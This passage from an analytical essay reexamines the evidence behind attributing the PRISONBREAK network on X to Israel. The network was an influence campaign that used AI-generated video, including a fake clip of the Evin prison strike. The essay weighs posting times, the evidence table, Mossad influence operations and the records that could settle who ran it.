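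The same people could have run both the channel and the network, or the operators could have sent the clip to the channel as an anonymous tip. Groups that document abuses often publish material from strangers, so the channel could have posted it in good faith. In either case, the operators would be responsible for the clip, and an earlier Telegram post would strengthen the case that they had prepared it.

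The text on Telegram resembles the network's later calls to free the prisoners. If it appeared before 12:05, it preceded the earliest of those calls by at least half an hour. The operators may have written both, or copied the idea along with the video. But the similarity is weak evidence of a link, because a Tehran resident who filmed the smoke that day also thought someone was trying to open the prison.

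If the Telegram post came after 12:05:43, @KarNiloufar's post remains the earliest known copy, and the channel may have taken the clip from X. The network would then be much more likely to have made the clip, though its operators could still have received it from someone else.

Alimardani and Gregory write that the clip reached social media within an hour of the strike, so it could have appeared before or after it. Public Telegram channels show the time of every post, so anyone with a link to this post could check which came first, unless the channel's owner has deleted it.

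## The evidence about who ran the network

Fittarelli and colleagues write that they "cannot conclusively attribute PRISONBREAK". They think an Israeli government agency most likely ran it, either alone or with an outside contractor. They rate the likelihood of Israeli involvement as "high", of US government responsibility as "medium-high", and of any other government's responsibility as "low".

Israel is still the most plausible candidate, but the evidence favors it less strongly than the researchers' scoring suggests. The researchers also compared only governments, and the main evidence against a private group is the unproven claim that the operators knew about the Evin strike in advance.

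The three ratings can't be ordinary probabilities, because if one government ran the network and it was probably Israel, then it was probably not the United States. The "medium-high" rating for the United States seems to mean only that the evidence does not rule out US responsibility. Both ratings could be high if the two governments ran the network together, but the researchers do not list that possibility.

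The researchers also vary their wording about the contractor. In their key findings, they describe a possible sub-contractor working under an Israeli agency's "close supervision". In their conclusions, they write that the timing and preparation suggest "some kind of connection to the Israeli state". The looser wording is easier to defend, because no published evidence shows who supervised the work.

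### The ten items of evidence

The researchers used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method that Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. An analyst lists the possible explanations, checks each piece of evidence against all of them, and prefers the one with the least evidence against it. Evidence in favour counts for less because it often fits several explanations. In Heuer's example, a doctor can infer from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but not which illness the patient has.

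Fittarelli and colleagues scored ten items in this way:

| Evidence | Israel | United States | Another government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance knowledge of Israeli military action | Fits | Either way | Against |
| Posts synchronised with Israeli military action | Fits | Either way | Against |
| Skilled use of AI video tools | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Consistent use of Persian | Fits | Fits | Fits |
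| Calls for an uprising | Fits | Fits | Either way |
| Coordination with @TelAviv_Tehran | Fits | Either way | Against |
| Activity began the day before Trump's inauguration | Fits | Either way | Either way |
| Posting hours match a Middle Eastern working day | Fits | Either way | Fits (some governments in the region) |
| Resemblance to campaigns attributed to Israel | Fits | Against | Against |
| Sa'ar shared the Evin clip and never retracted it | Fits | Either way | Against |
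| **Total** | **10 fit** | **3 fit, 1 against, 6 either way** | **3 fit, 5 against, 2 either way** |

Heuer's method compares explanations by how much evidence counts against each one. None of the evidence counts against Israel and one item counts against the United States, so the case for Israel is less decisive than its score of ten out of ten suggests.

The researchers' text makes a stronger case against US responsibility than their table does. The text describes Sa'ar's post, the promotion of a pro-Israel account and the posting hours as "inconsistent" with US responsibility, but the table scores all three as "either way". If the text is right, four items count against the United States, almost as many as the five against another government, and the US rating of "medium-high" is much too high.

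### Items that decide little

The network's skilled use of AI and consistent use of Persian don't help identify who ran it, because any of these governments could have hired Persian speakers and paid for a video generator.

The calls for an uprising are only slightly more useful. The researchers cite Trump's 22 June post about regime change to show that the calls fit US aims. But the network had told Iranians to rise up a week earlier, and many of the Iranian government's other enemies wanted the same thing.

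The researchers do not explain why starting on 19 January 2025 fits Israel better than anyone else. One possible reason is that 19 January was a Sunday, which is a working day in Israel but part of the weekend in the United States, though a single date is very weak evidence.

The network's resemblance to other campaigns attributed to Israel is the only evidence the researchers count against the United States having run it. As an example, they cite an investigation by the journalists Jack Poulson and Lee Fang into Persian-language advertisements aimed at Iranian security officials, nuclear scientists and their relatives abroad. The advertisements were apparently meant to recruit people for the Mossad. One used a picture of a baby to draw people to a form that encouraged Iranians to help overthrow their government. Google last showed it on 7 June, six days before the war.

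That campaign had a similar aim, but it used paid advertisements to find recruits, while PRISONBREAK used invented Iranians to stir up a crowd. Even a closer match would not be evidence against US responsibility, because allies can run similar campaigns against a shared enemy. The item should be marked "either way", which would leave nothing in the table against US responsibility.

### One morning, counted several times

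The researchers inferred that the operators had advance knowledge, mainly from how quickly the Evin posts appeared. They then counted the timing again as a separate piece of evidence, so the same posts count twice towards attributing the network to Israel rather than to another government.

The evidence about Sa'ar also depends on the Evin strike, as does part of the case for coordination with @TelAviv_Tehran, which posted its own Evin video that day. If the operators were only reacting to the news, or copied the clip from Telegram, several pieces of evidence become weaker together.

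There is less evidence of close timing on other days. Fittarelli and colleagues write that the network shared videos of unrest "at the same time" as Israel's first strikes, early on 13 June. But the earliest post they cite from that day went up at 12:17 p.m. Tehran time, according to the posts' identification numbers. Anyone following the news could have posted it by then.

If the operators knew about the Evin strike beforehand, that would be strong evidence that the network was not run by most other governments or most private groups. It would be weaker evidence against the United States, which had entered the war the day before the strike. The researchers reply that US officials apparently did not know in advance about Israel's attack on Hamas officials in Doha that September. But Qatar hosts a US base, so Israel had an obvious reason to keep that attack from Washington. It had less reason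 to hide a strike on Tehran from a country that was also bombing Iran.

### What still separates the candidates

The network's posting hours are modest evidence against a team in Washington, where the working day would have started at about 2 a.m. in summer. But a US team could have worked from the Middle East, and the hours also fit Saudi Arabia, Turkey and other countries in the region.

The days on which the network posted may help identify who ran it. Fittarelli and colleagues cite 13 of its posts from 25 June onward, after the ceasefire. The posts' identification numbers indicate that they went up on nine different days, all between Sunday and Thursday, the usual working week in Israel. Nine days chosen at random would all miss Friday and Saturday about 5% of the time. The researchers chose these posts for their content, so this is only a hint, and Saudi Arabia and several other Arab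 countries have the same working week. The network also posted on Fridays and Saturdays during the war.

The full posting data would be a much better test, especially around Jewish, Muslim and American holidays. The researchers have the data, but to make their published chart easier to read, they left out the days without posts, which would show when the team took time off.

The link with @TelAviv_Tehran is some evidence that the network's operator sympathised with Israel. But the researchers have only medium confidence in the link, and their phrase "explicit promotion" overstates their evidence of shared videos and shared reposters. They do not show PRISONBREAK accounts recommending @TelAviv_Tehran to their followers. A private supporter of Israel could also have run @TelAviv_Tehran.

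Sa'ar's post adds very little to the evidence about who ran the network. DW reported that major news organisations also used the clip, and their use of it does not suggest that they helped to make it. Sa'ar probably did not get the clip from them, because the news site NZCity says major outlets included it after he shared it. But it had already been on X for an hour, and a minister looking for footage of his own country's air strike had good reason to use it.

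Sa'ar could have made the same mistake if another government or a group of exiles had made the clip, so his post should not count as evidence against either possibility. It might even be slight evidence against a carefully run Israeli operation, because its operators would not want a minister drawing attention to their material. His failure to retract the post does not show that he knew where the clip came from.

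His post would be much stronger evidence if he had received the file privately. Investigators could test this by comparing his copy with the ones on X and Telegram. If his was longer or sharper than any earlier public version, he or his staff probably had another source.

After these corrections, the comparison looks like this:

- **Israel and the United States:** The posting hours and the link with @TelAviv_Tehran favour Israel, but neither rules out the United States.
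- **Israel and another government:** Advance knowledge would strongly favour Israel if anyone could prove it. Without it, the link with @TelAviv_Tehran is the best evidence.
- **Israel and a private group:** Almost everything depends on advance knowledge.

### The missing explanation

An exile organisation or a few wealthy sympathisers could have run the network without a government's help. Such a group would write in Persian and call for an uprising. It could have bought old accounts, paid for reposts and hired people to work office hours. If it supported Israel, it might also have shared material with @TelAviv_Tehran.

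Two points make it less likely that a private group ran the network, but they do not rule it out. First, an exile organisation would normally want recruits, donations or credit. Some accounts supported Reza Pahlavi, but the network is not known to have promoted any organisation. Second, months of steady work on dozens of accounts would have cost money.

The line between a government and a private group may also be less clear than it appears in the table. IBTimes UK reports that five people with direct knowledge of the separate Pahlavi campaign spoke to Haaretz and TheMarker. One said that Israeli government money had "indirectly funded" it through a private contractor. If PRISONBREAK worked the same way, the people writing the posts might have had little contact with any government agency.

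Ynet published the closest thing to a challenge to the attribution. It quotes the researchers as saying that the network was small for a country with Israel's abilities, and that Iranian exiles or even Iranian intelligence might have run it. Neither claim is in Citizen Lab's report, and Ynet does not say where the quotation came from.

The network's small size is weak evidence against government involvement, because a government can run small projects and researchers may have found only part of a larger one. The same doubt would apply to the United States.

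One theory is that Iranian intelligence ran the network as a trap to identify dissidents. Fittarelli and colleagues exclude Iran because it was the target, but that is not quite enough, since a trap would be designed to look like an enemy operation. Still, it is hard to see why Iran's government would encourage a bank run and a prison break during a war, and there is no published evidence that it used the network to find anyone.

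### Israel's means and motive

The best new evidence about Israel's capabilities came out after Citizen Lab's report. In *Secret Mossad branch revealed*, Ilnai (2026) interviewed the founder of the Mossad's influence branch, whom the article calls O. The agency set up the branch in 2021 to work on Iran and Lebanon. O. gathered ideas from advertisers and political campaigners and used opinion polls conducted inside Iran.

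In November 2022 the Mossad branch leaked an old photograph of an Iranian minister, Rostam Ghasemi, embracing a woman without a headscarf. Ghasemi resigned within days. The Mossad was therefore already running influence operations against Iran before the PRISONBREAK accounts joined X in 2023.

O. also says that on the first day of the June 2025 war, the branch released pictures of Mossad agents inside Iran to make the government look less powerful. The network's posts about unrest that day had a similar message. The branch ran fictitious accounts and also created online influencers with AI, though Ilnai places the influencers in the months after the war.

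None of this identifies PRISONBREAK, which the article does not mention. The article also contains evidence against Mossad involvement, since it says that regime change was not one of the agency's objectives in June 2025, whereas the network was calling for it. Another Israeli agency could have had different aims. The officials who spoke to Ilnai also had a reason to play down their earlier ambitions, because critics were then blaming the Mossad for failing to bring down Iran's government.

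The United States has also run similar operations. A reader commenting under Schneier's post recalls that the Stanford Internet Observatory described fake accounts used in US operations against Iran's government in 2022. This history makes either country a plausible suspect but doesn't establish which one ran this network.

### Official responses and outside support

The Israeli government has neither confirmed nor denied running PRISONBREAK, as far as the published coverage shows. Its embassy in Washington did not immediately respond when CyberScoop asked about the findings. Citizen Lab's report mentions questioning the BBC and notifying X, but not asking Israel for comment.

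Israel's military had already declined to answer questions from Myers and colleagues about psychological operations during the June war. The Mossad did not respond to their questions about a different X account, run by someone who claimed to be the agency's Persian-language spokesman and offered money and medical help to Iranians who revolted. This silence is weak evidence either way, because intelligence agencies often refuse to discuss covert work whether or not an accusation is true.

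There is little independent support for the attribution. In July 2025, Myers and colleagues reported that researchers considered the Evin posts and video "an Israeli ruse". The only researcher they name in connection with the network is Linvill, who later co-wrote Citizen Lab's report. About three weeks earlier, CBS News had reported that Linvill said it was not clear who was behind the videos. He may have found more evidence in between, but Myers and colleagues do not describe any that would identify the operator.

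Schneier writes that the operation was "probably conducted by Israel", but his post summarises Citizen Lab's findings and adds no evidence. Some news stories leave out the uncertainty. CyberScoop's headline includes "likely", but its opening sentence calls the network "Israeli-backed". IBTimes UK describes the operation as one of the first "confirmed" examples of a state using such methods, although the researchers did not confirm that a state was responsible.

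The Haaretz and TheMarker investigation is more independent because it had its own sources. It makes Israeli responsibility more plausible by showing that government-supported work of this kind existed, but its sources described a different campaign.

### The records that could settle it

X could answer many of the remaining questions from its records, which should include full email addresses, any phone numbers, and the IP addresses used to open and run the accounts. A sudden change of location before January 2025 would suggest that the operators had bought the accounts. Repeated logins from one office would be much stronger evidence than posting hours, though operators can disguise their location.

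The full name of the email domain starting with "b" would show whether half the network really used the same domain. Investigators could then try to find out who owned, hosted and paid for it. If it belonged to a dealer in fake accounts, the dealer's sales records would matter more.

If the clip's maker used a commercial video generator, the company behind it might also have logs of who uploaded the photograph of the Evin gate and when. An upload from before the bombing would be strong evidence that the clip was prepared in advance, while one from after the first explosions would show that it was a quick reaction. The company would have no such logs if the maker ran the software on a private computer.

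Identifying the company that ran the accounts might not reveal its client. In 2024, Meta and OpenAI linked another covert campaign to STOIC, a Tel Aviv company believed to be working for the Israeli government, according to CyberScoop. David Agranovich, a policy director at Meta, told CyberScoop that such companies hide "the client who's behind them". Fittarelli and colleagues name two other Israeli companies, Team Jorge and Archimedes Group, that sold covert campaigns to clients around the world, so an Israeli contractor's involvement would not prove that Israel was the client.

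Payment records, a contract or testimony from someone who worked on the project could connect the people who ran the accounts to whoever hired them. Investigators would also need to check who approved the messages. No one has published records or testimony of this kind.
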